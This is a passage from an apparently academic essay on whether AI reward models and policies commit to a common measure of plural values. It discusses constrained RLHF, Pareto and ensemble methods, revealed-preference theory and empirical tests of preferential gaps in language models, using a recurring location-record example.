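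If a fixed penalty of λ per unit of harm replaces the limit, the policy's score is p − λp, or p(1 − λ). The best policy always acts if λ is below 1 and never acts if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every probability scores zero and the policy that acts a quarter of the time ties with all the others, so no fixed penalty makes it the unique best policy.

*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that developers can solve a constrained problem by finding the right penalty, adding it to the reward and solving the resulting ordinary problem. A constrained problem may require a random policy, while an ordinary reward problem always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which the best policy takes one action two thirds of the time.

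Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by giving the policy the current penalty, λ, as an input. In the example, if λ rises by 0.03 after each helpful act and falls by 0.01 after each refusal, and the policy acts only when λ is below 1, it settles into a cycle of one act and three refusals. This meets the limit without choosing at random. But the system must keep measuring harm separately after training.

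*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies a constraint of this kind to language models. Raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which spares them the confusion of weighing one against the other. A reward model r learns from the helpfulness judgments, and a cost model c learns from the harmlessness judgments. Training then maximizes average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping average cost at or below a limit d.

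To enforce the limit, the algorithm trains the policy on r − λc, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. It estimates separate reward and cost advantages for each response, combines them, and divides by 1 + λ to keep the updates from growing with λ. *Safe RLHF* reports that three rounds of fine-tuning reduced harmful responses and improved performance.

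At any given moment, Safe RLHF trains on one number. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that, in general, once λ is fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on a scalar reward. Safe RLHF differs from a fixed weighted sum because λ, which sets the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, changes during training.

The KL penalty narrows that difference. Under it, the best policy's odds of acting are the reference model's odds times e^((1−λ)/β). If the reference model acts half the time and β is 0.1, a fixed λ of about 1.11 makes the best policy act exactly a quarter of the time. Developers who knew that number in advance could have aimed at the same policy by training on the single reward r − 1.11c. More generally, when some policy meets the limit with room to spare, the KL penalty ensures that a suitable fixed multiplier exists.

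They would not know the multiplier in advance, though, and it doesn't measure how bad the harm is. If the reference model acted 90 percent of the time, the multiplier would have to be about 1.33. The harm and the limit are the same in both cases, but the second model needs a larger penalty to get under the limit. So Safe RLHF may end with a definite exchange rate that no rater or developer endorsed.

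The developers do endorse the limit, which is a judgment about harm alone. The limit applies to average harm, so a policy that is harmless in most conversations could meet it while being very harmful in a few. Later methods have tried to tighten the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF (2025), which requires a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the moving multiplier to models that handle images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

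### Choosing the trade-off at use

All these methods except the one by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues settle the trade-off before anyone uses the model, but developers can postpone it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response. Vamplew and colleagues describe a method by Rame and colleagues that fine-tunes one copy of a model for each objective, then blends the copies' parameters at run time in the proportions a user wants. They also describe an agent by Harland and colleagues that learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies and watches how a person reacts. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologizes, revises its estimate of their priorities and switches to another policy.

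Such systems can be used without first settling an exchange rate between values, and priorities can change without retraining. However, Vamplew and colleagues note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient for only a few objectives, typically two to four, while the ten values in Schwartz's theory would require ten.

*The Specification Trap* concedes that a Pareto frontier can represent plural values, but argues that acting still requires selecting one policy from the frontier, which means trading those values off. It concludes that multi-objective methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it."

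The office can select a policy without using weights, though. Suppose the frontier consists of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), and the office picks the middle option because it wants at least 5 on each value. That rule sets a minimum for each value on its own scale and never converts one into the other. An analyst could describe the choice with weights afterwards, but any privacy weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would fit. If the middle option were (4, 4) and the office required at least 3 on each value, no weights would fit.

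An arbitrary pick also doesn't have to mean, in the words of *The Specification Trap*, "abandoning the claim to value-alignment." Picking at random from the frontier for the location record would still respect the reviewers' only firm preference. And people don't have to judge every case. In the liver example, policymakers could look at the frontier once and adopt a rule, though the rule would settle later trade-offs in advance.

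More seriously, Pareto frontiers often include far too many options. In an example from Wang, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, because the cake does better on one objective, but nobody finds that choice hard. Wang adds that Pareto optimality also can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. The three verdicts about the location record happen to match the frontier, but many other verdicts would not.

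Adding heads makes it rarer for one response to beat another on every value. Suppose each head were equally likely to score either of two responses higher, independently of the others. One response would then win on every head half the time with two heads, but only about once in 262,000 pairs with ArmoRM's 19. Real heads agree more often than that, but a response that is better on 18 objectives and slightly more verbose still doesn't count as better.

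### Preferring only what every model prefers

Wang's own proposal ranks more options than a Pareto frontier but fewer than a single score. An agent would contain several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently, and it would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher. The agent would be indifferent if every model scored the options equally, and would treat the choice as hard if their rankings differed.

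The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On their account, neither of two options is better, and they aren't equal, when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare someone facing such a choice to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking.

Suppose the privacy and rescue scores are 2 and 8 for A, 3 and 8 for A+, and 8 and 2 for B. One reward model weights privacy at 0.4 and rescue at 0.6, and the other reverses these weights.

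| Reply | Score with privacy weight 0.4 | Score with privacy weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A (full release) | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| A+ (trimmed release) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B (withhold) | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Both models score A+ above A, but they differ on how B ranks against each of them. The ensemble therefore reproduces the reviewers' verdicts and passes the small-improvement test. It also handles lopsided choices. Suppose another reply scored 7 for privacy and 9 for rescue. B would be slightly more private, so both replies would be Pareto optimal, but the models would score the new reply 8.2 and 7.8, and both would rank it above B.

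However, the ensemble still has exchange rates, because each model has its own. Across the models, one unit of privacy is worth between two thirds and one and a half units of rescue. This range leaves a gap in the ranking, but the values are not incommensurable in the strict sense, since each model still measures both on one scale. Models that weighed whole replies in context, instead of using fixed weights, would avoid this.

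The limits of the range also have to be exact, so developers who can't justify one precise weight would have to justify two. In the example, raising the trimmed release's privacy score from 3 to 4.1 would make both models prefer it to withholding, while raising it to 3.9 would not. The ensemble also almost never ranks two options as equal. With two values, if two options have equal weighted totals under two different sets of weights, they must have the same score on each value. The agent could therefore never be indifferent between more privacy and a better chance of rescue, even if the reviewers were.

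Wang proposes the ensemble without testing it. Developers already train groups of reward models, but *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes such ensembles as a way to handle uncertainty about the reward. The models in these ensembles all estimate the same target, so their estimates should converge with more data. The outputs of Wang's models should still differ however much data there is, because each model represents a different permissible trade-off.

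*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to a working version. Its method learns a small set of reward functions that together explain people's conflicting judgments, and the set fits those judgments better than the best possible single deterministic reward. For the location record, one function could rank A+ first, A second and B last, while another ranked B first, A+ second and A last. Given equal shares, the two functions would exactly reproduce the raters' unanimous preference for A+ over A and their even splits on B. But they would fit the record equally well whether each rater was torn or half the raters firmly favored each side. Wang's proposal concerns only the first case.

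The ensemble keeps the gap only if developers don't reduce its scores to one number, either in training or when the assistant acts. Pairwise calibration keeps the rankings separate by training a policy for each reward function. Averaging the scores of the two models in the table would instead give 5.5 for A+ and 5.0 for both A and B, and the false preference for the trimmed release over withholding would return. Judging each reply by its worse score, as robust optimization does when the right weights are uncertain, has the same effect, since A+ gets 5.0 and the other two get 4.4.

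## Whether being representable by a number amounts to a commitment

Whatever rewards developers train on, an analyst can find some number that the finished policy maximizes. That number describes the policy's preferences completely if preferences are only patterns in its choices. But if preferences are what produce the choices, the number could fit every choice and still misdescribe the preferences.

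### Patterns in choices or causes of choices

Economists have long disagreed about this. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view behaviorism and the second mentalism, which amounts to realism about preferences. Their main opponents, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argued for a "mindless economics" in 2008. They hold that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. They also think a theory should ideally describe people as maximizing some function.

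Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists work from old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Whether people maximize a single function is also an empirical question. Herbert Simon proposed that they settle for options that are good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer that they use quick rules of thumb. Either account might explain choices better than maximization does, and economists can't rule it out by deciding in advance what form a theory must take.

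The positive case for realism rests on ordinary scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions require preferences or utilities, so economists should provisionally accept that those exist too. This argument doesn't automatically extend to AI policies, because we don't yet know whether the best explanation of a language model's choices includes a utility function. On the realist view, then, a commitment to a common measure would have to explain a policy's choices, but the view doesn't establish that any policy has such a commitment.

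Dietrich and List concede that the dispute hardly matters in the simplest case, where someone's choices fit exactly one ranking. It matters more in cases like that of the polite dinner guest in their account of context. In Amartya Sen's version, the guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices, but a rule of politeness, a wish for approval, or a ranking of apples paired with occasions would. These explanations predict the same choices of apple, but they could differ in what they predict the guest would do elsewhere or say when asked.

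Dietrich and List borrow two terms from Peter Wakker to distinguish kinds of models. A "paramorphic" model gets the choices right but not the process behind them, while a "homeomorphic" model gets both right. An analyst who derives a reward from a finished policy guarantees that the reward fits the policy's choices, but has not yet learned anything about the process behind them.

### Whether choosing shows that options were comparable

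Philosophers also disagree about what a choice reveals about the options. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values reports Joseph Raz's view that reason can make two options eligible without ranking them, and that the will then selects one. John Finnis similarly holds that only the choosing itself settles which option a person takes.

Donald Regan objects that a choice made without an adequate reason for going one way would make no sense to the person making it. The decision would be "something that happened to the agent rather than something she did." If her wants settle the matter, Regan thinks they would need reasons behind them, and he finds it implausible that those reasons would become available only after the original ones had run out. He holds that, of any two items described in enough detail, either one is better or they are precisely equal.

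If Regan is right, a choice that makes sense to the chooser is a sign that the options were comparable. But his argument doesn't rule out that people or machines sometimes choose in other ways. A language model's reply usually depends on a random draw from its probabilities. When the draw favors release over withholding, the outcome is much like what Regan's objection describes as merely happening to an agent. To apply his argument to a policy, we would first have to show that the policy chooses for reasons, and we can't show that just from the fact that it produced a reply.

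Comparability also wouldn't guarantee a complete ranking in the sense used here. James Griffin argues that two items can be "roughly equal", and Chang argues that they can be on a par. In an example from Derek Parfit, judges of a literary prize find a poet and a novelist roughly equal. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but not necessarily better than the novelist. The judges have compared all three writers, yet their verdicts still show the pattern that the small-improvement test is meant to detect.

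People may also choose without weighing the values. Elizabeth Anderson imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks people ordinarily approach such a moral choice by asking what the daughter owes to her mother and to her friend, not which relationship is worth more. Chang replies that the two could be comparable even without a value in common.

In an experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001), people chose between ordinary goods, money, and things that lose value if traded, such as friendship. They tended to favor things like friendship, and choices between these and money were the easiest. Beattie and Barlas took this to support the view that people apply a rule in such cases instead of calculating a trade-off. If so, a person who always picks friendship over money need not put a very high price on friendship. Similarly, we can't infer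 that an assistant assigns medical records a very high value just because it always protects them.

### Rewriting a theory as the maximization of a ranking

The claim that every policy maximizes a number resembles one that moral philosophers have debated. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same verdicts as that theory. In 1993, James Dreier described how to do this by building whatever the rival theory treats as relevant into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* represents an absolute ban on lying as an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies.

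Many people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so on a ranking shared by everyone, Abe should break his. The consequentializer therefore needs a ranking that mentions the agent's *own* acts, and gives Abe one on which his own broken promise is worse than Bert's and Carl's together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes several reasons for rewriting a nonconsequentialist theory as a ranking of outcomes. Dreier thinks that if two theories agree about every act in every possible world, they are the same theory in two notations, just as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature. Douglas Portmore holds that an agent's reasons for preferring one outcome to another explain why acts are right or wrong, so he would give up some of the original theory's verdicts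 before accepting an implausible ranking. Seth Lazar rewrites his own nonconsequentialist theory as a ranking so that he can use decision theory when information is incomplete, and he doesn't claim that the ranking explains anything.

An analyst who computes a reward from a finished policy is in Lazar's position. The reward may be useful, but the claim that the policy acts as it does *because* of that reward is more like Portmore's and needs further support. Dreier's view doesn't provide that support. If matching verdicts make two descriptions equivalent, a policy that maximizes a score also follows whatever rules give the same answers. The encyclopedia makes this point by "Kantianizing" utilitarianism. If we assume that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure, a Kantian will reach all the utilitarian's verdicts.

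Theories that imply the same verdicts can imply different ones when a belief changes. Suppose a believer thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever maximizes pleasure. This believer agrees with a utilitarian about every act. But if both became convinced that God wanted people to torture children for fun, only the believer would have to conclude that doing so was right.

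Some theories resist rewriting even at the level of verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines a consequentialist theory as one that maximizes exactly one complete ranking of outcomes. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its verdicts don't depend on who is choosing.
2. Every choice includes at least one permissible option.
3. If x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

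Brown calls the third condition dominance. A theory that permits any outcome with at least 80 percent of the best available well-being violates it. With outcomes worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the outcome worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the third outcome is worth 60 instead of 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the first two outcomes are both permissible.

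A policy that followed the reviewers' verdicts on the location record would violate dominance and the weak axiom for the same reason. It would permit the full release when the only alternative was withholding, but not when the trimmed release (A+) was also available. Brown's example of a theory that does not weigh one person's well-being against another's has the same structure.

A consequentializer can drop completeness and count an option as permissible when no available option is better. Brown thinks this is the right way to understand "best" if some options are incomparable. For example, someone who promises to show a visitor one of Britain's most impressive sights keeps the promise by showing them Salisbury Cathedral if no sight is more impressive, even if its impressiveness can't be compared with Stonehenge's. On this approach, the policy for the location record maximizes an incomplete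 ranking. But a single score can't represent an incomplete ranking the way it can represent a complete one, so this doesn't help anyone who wants to find a common measure in the policy.

The other solution is to give each agent, or each set of options, its own ranking. Brown objects that too many rankings then fit, because we can change how outcomes for different agents compare without affecting any verdict. The theory therefore no longer identifies one thing to maximize. Reward models allow the same freedom, since adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. If an analyst can make a reward fit only by scoring each situation separately, the fit is not evidence of a scale that runs across situations.

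### One policy, many goals

Even when a policy does pursue a goal, its choices alone can't identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this as part of a study of how machines might learn human values from human behavior. They describe a chooser by a reward function R and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns a reward into a policy. A pair fits the policy π if

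$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward fits every policy under some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. To find simpler pairs, let the reward R_π be 1 for the action that the policy takes in each situation and 0 for any other. Armstrong and Mindermann show that each of these pairs fits:

- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with R_π.
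- An indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with −R_π.

Suppose the assistant always gives the trimmed release (A+). Then R_π scores A+ at 1 and the other two replies at 0, so the greedy planner picks A+. Under −R_π, A+ scores −1 and the others still score 0, so the anti-greedy planner also picks A+. On this second, perverse reading, the assistant wants above all to avoid trimmed releases but always gives one.

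More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. A preference for simple explanations would not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. They argue that degenerate pairs like those above are among the simplest, and that reversing both parts of a sensible pair makes the program only slightly longer. This part of the argument is less formal and assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

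They use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show how serious the mistake could be. If a machine can't tell which reward is right, then whatever policy it adopts, its shortfall under at least one of the candidate rewards will be at least half the largest possible. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the person's planner or reward that observation can't provide.

A behaviorist can easily answer the perverse pair, because maximizing R and minimizing −R are the same thing in two notations. The indifferent planner is harder to answer because it describes the assistant as having no goal at all. But developers, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, can alter the system as well as watch it. If the assistant stores its rewards somewhere and an engineer raises the entry for withholding from 0 to 2, a greedy assistant will withhold the record, while an indifferent or anti-greedy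 one will still give the trimmed release. If the engineer instead lowers the entry to −2, only the anti-greedy assistant will switch to withholding the record.

This also suggests that the perverse reading mislabels a penalty as a reward. For Dietrich and List, something is a preference partly because it motivates action. If a rise in a stored number drives the assistant away from an option, the number works as a penalty. This argument relies on the kind of assumption about how goals and actions are connected that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers must add, but the assumption seems modest.

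### A sum and a table of rules

Two hypothetical assistants handle requests for location records. The first takes the gain in the chance of rescue, in percentage points, subtracts 10 for each personal detail it would disclose, and releases the record if the result is positive. The second uses a table with two rules, releasing records to emergency services and withholding them from everyone else.

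| Request | Gain in chance of rescue | Details disclosed | Total | Sum | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training:* mountain rescue team | 60 | 2 | 40 | Release | Release |
| *Training:* ambulance crew | 40 | 1 | 30 | Release | Release |
| *Training:* insurer | 5 | 3 | −25 | Withhold | Withhold |
| *Training:* journalist | 0 | 2 | −20 | Withhold | Withhold |
| *New:* volunteer search party | 50 | 1 | 40 | Release | Withhold |
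| *New:* ambulance crew asking for the whole file | 5 | 6 | −55 | Withhold | Release |

The assistants agree on every training case, so a reward based on those decisions would be the same for both. A numerical score can also represent each assistant's choices. The second assistant's choices maximize a score that assigns 0 to withholding, 1 to release to emergency services, and −1 to release to anyone else. This score doesn't put privacy and rescue on a common scale, because neither is an input to it. To know whether an assistant is committed to a trade-off between them, we need evidence that distinguishes the two designs.

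An analyst who thinks the assistant sums should state that hypothesis before testing it on requests the assistant has never seen. The analyst doesn't need to know the exact weight per detail, because the training decisions fit any weight between about 1.7 and 30 points. Every weight in that range implies that the assistant will release information to the search party and withhold the whole file, so the hypothesis is wrong if the assistant does the reverse.

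Success would be evidence but not proof, because someone could add rows to the table for volunteers and whole files. Each new combination strengthens the case for a sum, because the table needs more rows while the sum stays the same.

If developers raise the penalty to 35 points per detail, the total for the mountain rescue team falls to −10, so the first assistant withholds that record. It still releases the records for the ambulance crew and the search party, whose totals are 5 and 15. As the penalty rises, releases should stop in order of gain per detail, first for the mountain team (30 points), then for the ambulance crew (40) and then for the search party (50). The second assistant has no penalty to raise, so developers would have to rewrite a rule. Reversing the rule for emergency services would block the mountain team and the ambulance crew together. With a language model, developers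 could change the penalty through an instruction or a little further training, then check whether releases stop in the predicted order on requests that the instruction or training left out.

**Altering one internal value.** Researchers could leave the mountain team's request as it is and change only the assistant's internal count of details, from 2 to 7. The first assistant's total would drop to −10, and it would withhold the record. If they then raised its internal figure for rescue from 60 to 80, the total would return to 10 and it would release the record. This second step tests whether privacy and rescue feed into a common quantity, because if they do, a change in one should be able to cancel a change in the other. The rule-following assistant would ignore both changes but would respond to a change in its record of who is asking. Finding a count of details inside the system wouldn't show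 this on its own, because the second assistant might count them just to list them in its reply.

Failing to find such a quantity would not settle the question either. Dietrich and List argue that the same mental state can have many physical forms, so psychology doesn't reduce neatly to neuroscience. If we know that a cat believes there is food in the kitchen, we can predict that it will go there without knowing which neurons are involved. A policy's exchange rate could likewise be spread across a network and still explain what the policy does. For such a policy, the first two tests might succeed before anyone knew where to make the third alteration.

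### Whether a behaviorist can accept these tests

Dietrich and List separate a claim about evidence, that economists should rely only on choices, from a claim about reality, that a theory's preferences and utilities correspond to nothing beyond choices. A behaviorist who accepts only the claim about evidence can use the first test, and can use the second when an instruction changes the weight, because the results are all choices. Such a behaviorist can even conclude that preferences and utilities correspond to something beyond choices. Dietrich and List point out that the phrase "revealed preference" suggests that choices reveal something other than themselves.

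The stricter behaviorist has more trouble. An assistant that sums values and one that follows an enormous table of rules could give the same reply to every possible request. On the stricter view, they would then have the same preferences, and an experiment on their internal values could not show otherwise. This seems to matter little for assistants that nobody will ever modify.

But developers do modify assistants. Suppose they train both on a few examples in which each detail subtracts 35 points. In an idealized case, the first assistant adjusts one penalty and changes its decisions on many other requests, while the second changes only the rows that the examples cover. The two assistants used to make the same choices, but now they choose differently. Real networks probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but a behaviorist who wants to predict what an assistant will do after retraining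 has a practical reason to care which one it resembles.

The behaviorist could respond by counting a system's reactions to training and to internal changes as behavior. The behaviorist could then accept all three tests, and whether the sum is "real" would matter much less to developers. But a number that fits the finished choices would no longer be enough to establish what the assistant prefers. Someone who claims that the assistant treats a rescue as worth disclosing a certain number of personal details would also have to say which disclosures it would stop making first if the penalty for each detail rose.

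## Whether a policy's choices can reveal a preferential gap

An assistant with no preference between releasing the location record and withholding it still has to reply to the rescuers. Researchers can only infer from its replies whether it has a preferential gap. Wang doubts that this can succeed, arguing that incomparability is a matter for conceptual and normative reflection and that choices alone can't clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty.

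Given enough menus, a policy's choices seem able to distinguish a preferential gap from a tie. Distinguishing a gap from uncertainty is much harder, and the formats researchers have used with language models make both distinctions more difficult.

### Gaps and ties on a menu

Suppose researchers could see every reply the assistant is willing to give. When its only options are the full release (A) and withholding (B), it is willing to choose either. When it can also remove the irrelevant detail (A+), it will choose A+ or B, but never A. This pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the axiom, since the assistant accepts A from {A, B}, it may choose B from {A, A+, B} only if it accepts A there too.

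No single ranking produces these choices, because the smaller menu requires A and B to rank equally and the larger one requires B to rank above A. If A and B were tied, only A+ would be acceptable on the larger menu, so B remaining acceptable there is the sign of a gap.

*Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006), by the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, replaces the weak axiom with a condition that allows for gaps. An option x holds up against y if the chooser is willing to choose x from some menu that also contains y. Under the condition, a chooser who accepts some options from a menu must also accept any other option there that holds up against all of them. A holds up against B but not against A+, so an assistant that accepts B and A+ may reject A. A chooser who meets the condition behaves as if they had a ranking, possibly with gaps, and accepted every option that nothing else on the menu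 beats. Tied options compare the same way with every third option, but when there is a gap between two options, a third may beat only one of them.

This is the small-improvement test again, with menus in place of the reviewers' reported verdicts. It works only if researchers can see all the acceptable replies. Suppose the assistant always withholds the record when it can, and otherwise chooses A+ over A. Its choices fit the ranking B, A+, A. It might have that ranking, or it might have a gap and a habit of withholding when it prefers neither option. Researchers can't tell which by repeating the same menus. They could try to shift the habit, for example by telling the assistant that the office normally releases records, but that might also give it a reason to release this one.

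Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Suppose the assistant has a complete ranking of the options for each possible state of the missing person. If the person is in immediate danger, it ranks A+ first, A second and B last. If not, it ranks B first, A+ second and A last. It doesn't know which is true, and it is willing to choose any option that might be best. So it will accept A or B from the smaller menu, and A+ or B from the larger one, just as an assistant with a gap would.

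Researchers can test whether an assistant has a preferential gap or is only uncertain by supplying the missing fact. An assistant that was only uncertain about how long the person could survive should then settle on one reply, while an assistant with a gap should go on accepting both. But this test rules out only one missing fact at a time, and it can't rule out uncertainty about how much privacy matters, which no fact about the case would resolve. Wang's objection therefore still applies to uncertainty about values.

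Economists have looked for gaps in people's preferences by giving them a way to avoid choosing. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, let people choose a bet with known odds, a bet with unknown odds, or a random device that would pick for them. Someone with complete preferences who likes better odds should be indifferent between the bets at no more than one level of the known odds, so using the device at several levels suggests either a gap or a liking for randomization. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people report that they couldn't rank two gambles. Some people did so, though not often, and their choices became less consistent when they had to pick, so forcing a choice can make a gap look like error.

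### What random replies leave open

A language model gives each reply with some probability, so researchers usually observe how often it chooses each option. The table shows the frequencies that five hypothetical assistants would produce. The frequencies in the fourth row are averages over prompts that list the options in either order.

| How the assistant chooses | A+ over A | A over B | A+ over B |
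|---|---|---|---|
| It ranks A and B equally and A+ above both | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| It has a gap and picks at random | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| It follows one of two complete rankings, drawn at random | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| It prefers A+ to A, but otherwise picks the option listed first | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| It ranks A+ slightly above A and B, but random noise raises or lowers both releases together | 100% | 50% | 52% |

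Only the tie has a clearly different pattern. Wang makes a related point about entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. An even split does not by itself identify a hard choice, because ties and uncertainty also produce even splits. In the middle column, for example, every row has 50 percent.

No Bradley-Terry score can fit the gap in the policy's odds in the second row, just as none could fit the reviewers' verdicts. The two even splits would require all three options to have equal scores, but A+ always beats A.

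Finding that no single score fits the choices doesn't establish a gap, because the assistant in the third row chooses with the same frequencies. It follows the ranking A+, A, B half the time and B, A+, A the other half. Adding a menu of all three options would not distinguish the two assistants, since both would choose A+ half the time and B half the time. On the account by Hájek and Rabinowicz that inspired Wang's ensemble, an assistant could both have a gap and switch between rankings, because a gap exists when either ranking is permissible. However, an assistant might switch for a worse reason, such as imitating different kinds of writers.

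Asking the assistant to choose between A and B and between B and A+ in the same conversation could distinguish an assistant that keeps one ranking throughout from one that picks at random each time. The first would never choose both A over B and B over A+, while the second would do so in a quarter of conversations. However, a language model can read its earlier answer, which may lead it to answer the second question consistently with the first.

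The fourth row shows that averaging over option order can create an apparent gap that exists in neither order alone. Experimenters often present each pair in both orders and average the results so that the first position doesn't favor either option. This assistant has a complete ranking in each order. It ranks A+ above A and A above B when the prompt lists release first, but ranks B above both when the prompt lists withholding first.

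The last assistant has a complete ranking in every respect. A and A+ are so similar that the same random noise affects both, so the assistant always chooses the slightly better A+ over A. When it compares either release with withholding (B), the noise is much larger than A+'s advantage over A. If A+ leads B by 0.1 on a Bradley-Terry scale, the assistant chooses A+ 52 percent of the time, and researchers would need thousands of replies to distinguish that rate from 50 percent.

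### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for patterns in models' choices that no single score could explain. They tested seven open-weight models, ranging from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, on four sets of 50 items. Given two items from a set, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers discarded replies that didn't pick one of the two items. The questions about jokes and sacrifice tested the models' own preferences, while the questions about cities and isotopes had correct answers.

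Their test uses a condition that holds whenever each option has a fixed score and independent random noise affects the choice. If i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},p_{jk})$$

where p is the probability that the first option beats the second. The gap in the table breaks this condition. A+ beats A every time, and A beats B half the time, so A+ should beat B every time. It does so only half the time.

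In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke the condition more than a single score with independent noise could explain. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each order and wording, so sampling noise and position bias can't account for all of it. The size of the effect varied a lot. The average shortfall exceeded its expected value by 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, but by 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on whom to sacrifice.

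These violations can come from a cycle of preferences, which can't fit into one order, as well as from a gap, where a preference is missing. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then tried to explain the inconsistencies as a mixture of complete rankings. In each ranking, the chance of choosing i over j is

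$$p_{ij}=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

where θ is an item's score and α is the chance of a coin flip. They included the coin flip because language models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. This is how one might expect a model with a gap to behave. But α is the same for every pair within a ranking, so it can't show whether the model flips coins over a few incomparable pairs or is simply erratic everywhere.

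The effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight, ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the sacrifice task. The highest values are doubtful because the method allowed at most five rankings and became less reliable at recovering them when the true number was five. Mixtures of rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the sacrifice and half-life tasks.

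The tasks with correct answers make it harder to read these mixtures as plural values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, though Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city. This looks like confusion about a fact. Mixtures also don't explain some of the inconsistencies. Gemma 4 31B had only one effective ranking on the sacrifice task, but it still violated the condition for a single score in every combination of wording and order.

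For comparison, human answers to the sacrifice questions produced about 2.6 effective rankings. The main ranking, with 59 percent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, protected doctors and executives. These figures pool votes from many people, so they can reflect disagreement between people who each have complete preferences. In the data on jokes, human raters could answer that neither joke was funnier, but Chawla and colleagues kept only the definite choices. That was reasonable for studying rankings, but it removed the answers most relevant to preferential gaps.

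In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found much less support for mixtures. They gave five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast) pairs of short scenarios in which someone violated a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The models answered without reasoning first. Each set of scenarios covered all 21 pairs of seven principles, which included physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, at one level of severity and in one presentation order. With six levels of severity, two orders and five models, there were 60 sets.

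The prompt allowed only "1" or "2" as an answer, so the model had to choose by its own judgment which was worse. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which avoids sampling noise. For 36 of the 60 sets, there was a single ranking that the model followed at least half the time on every pair. Only 8 sets had a ranking that it followed at least 90 percent of the time, and only 13 fit a mixture of rankings.

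A gap would pass two of these three tests. Under the ranking A+, A, B, the frequencies in the table are 100, 50 and 50 percent, so each meets the threshold of one half. For three options, the mixture test requires that

$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\leq 1$$

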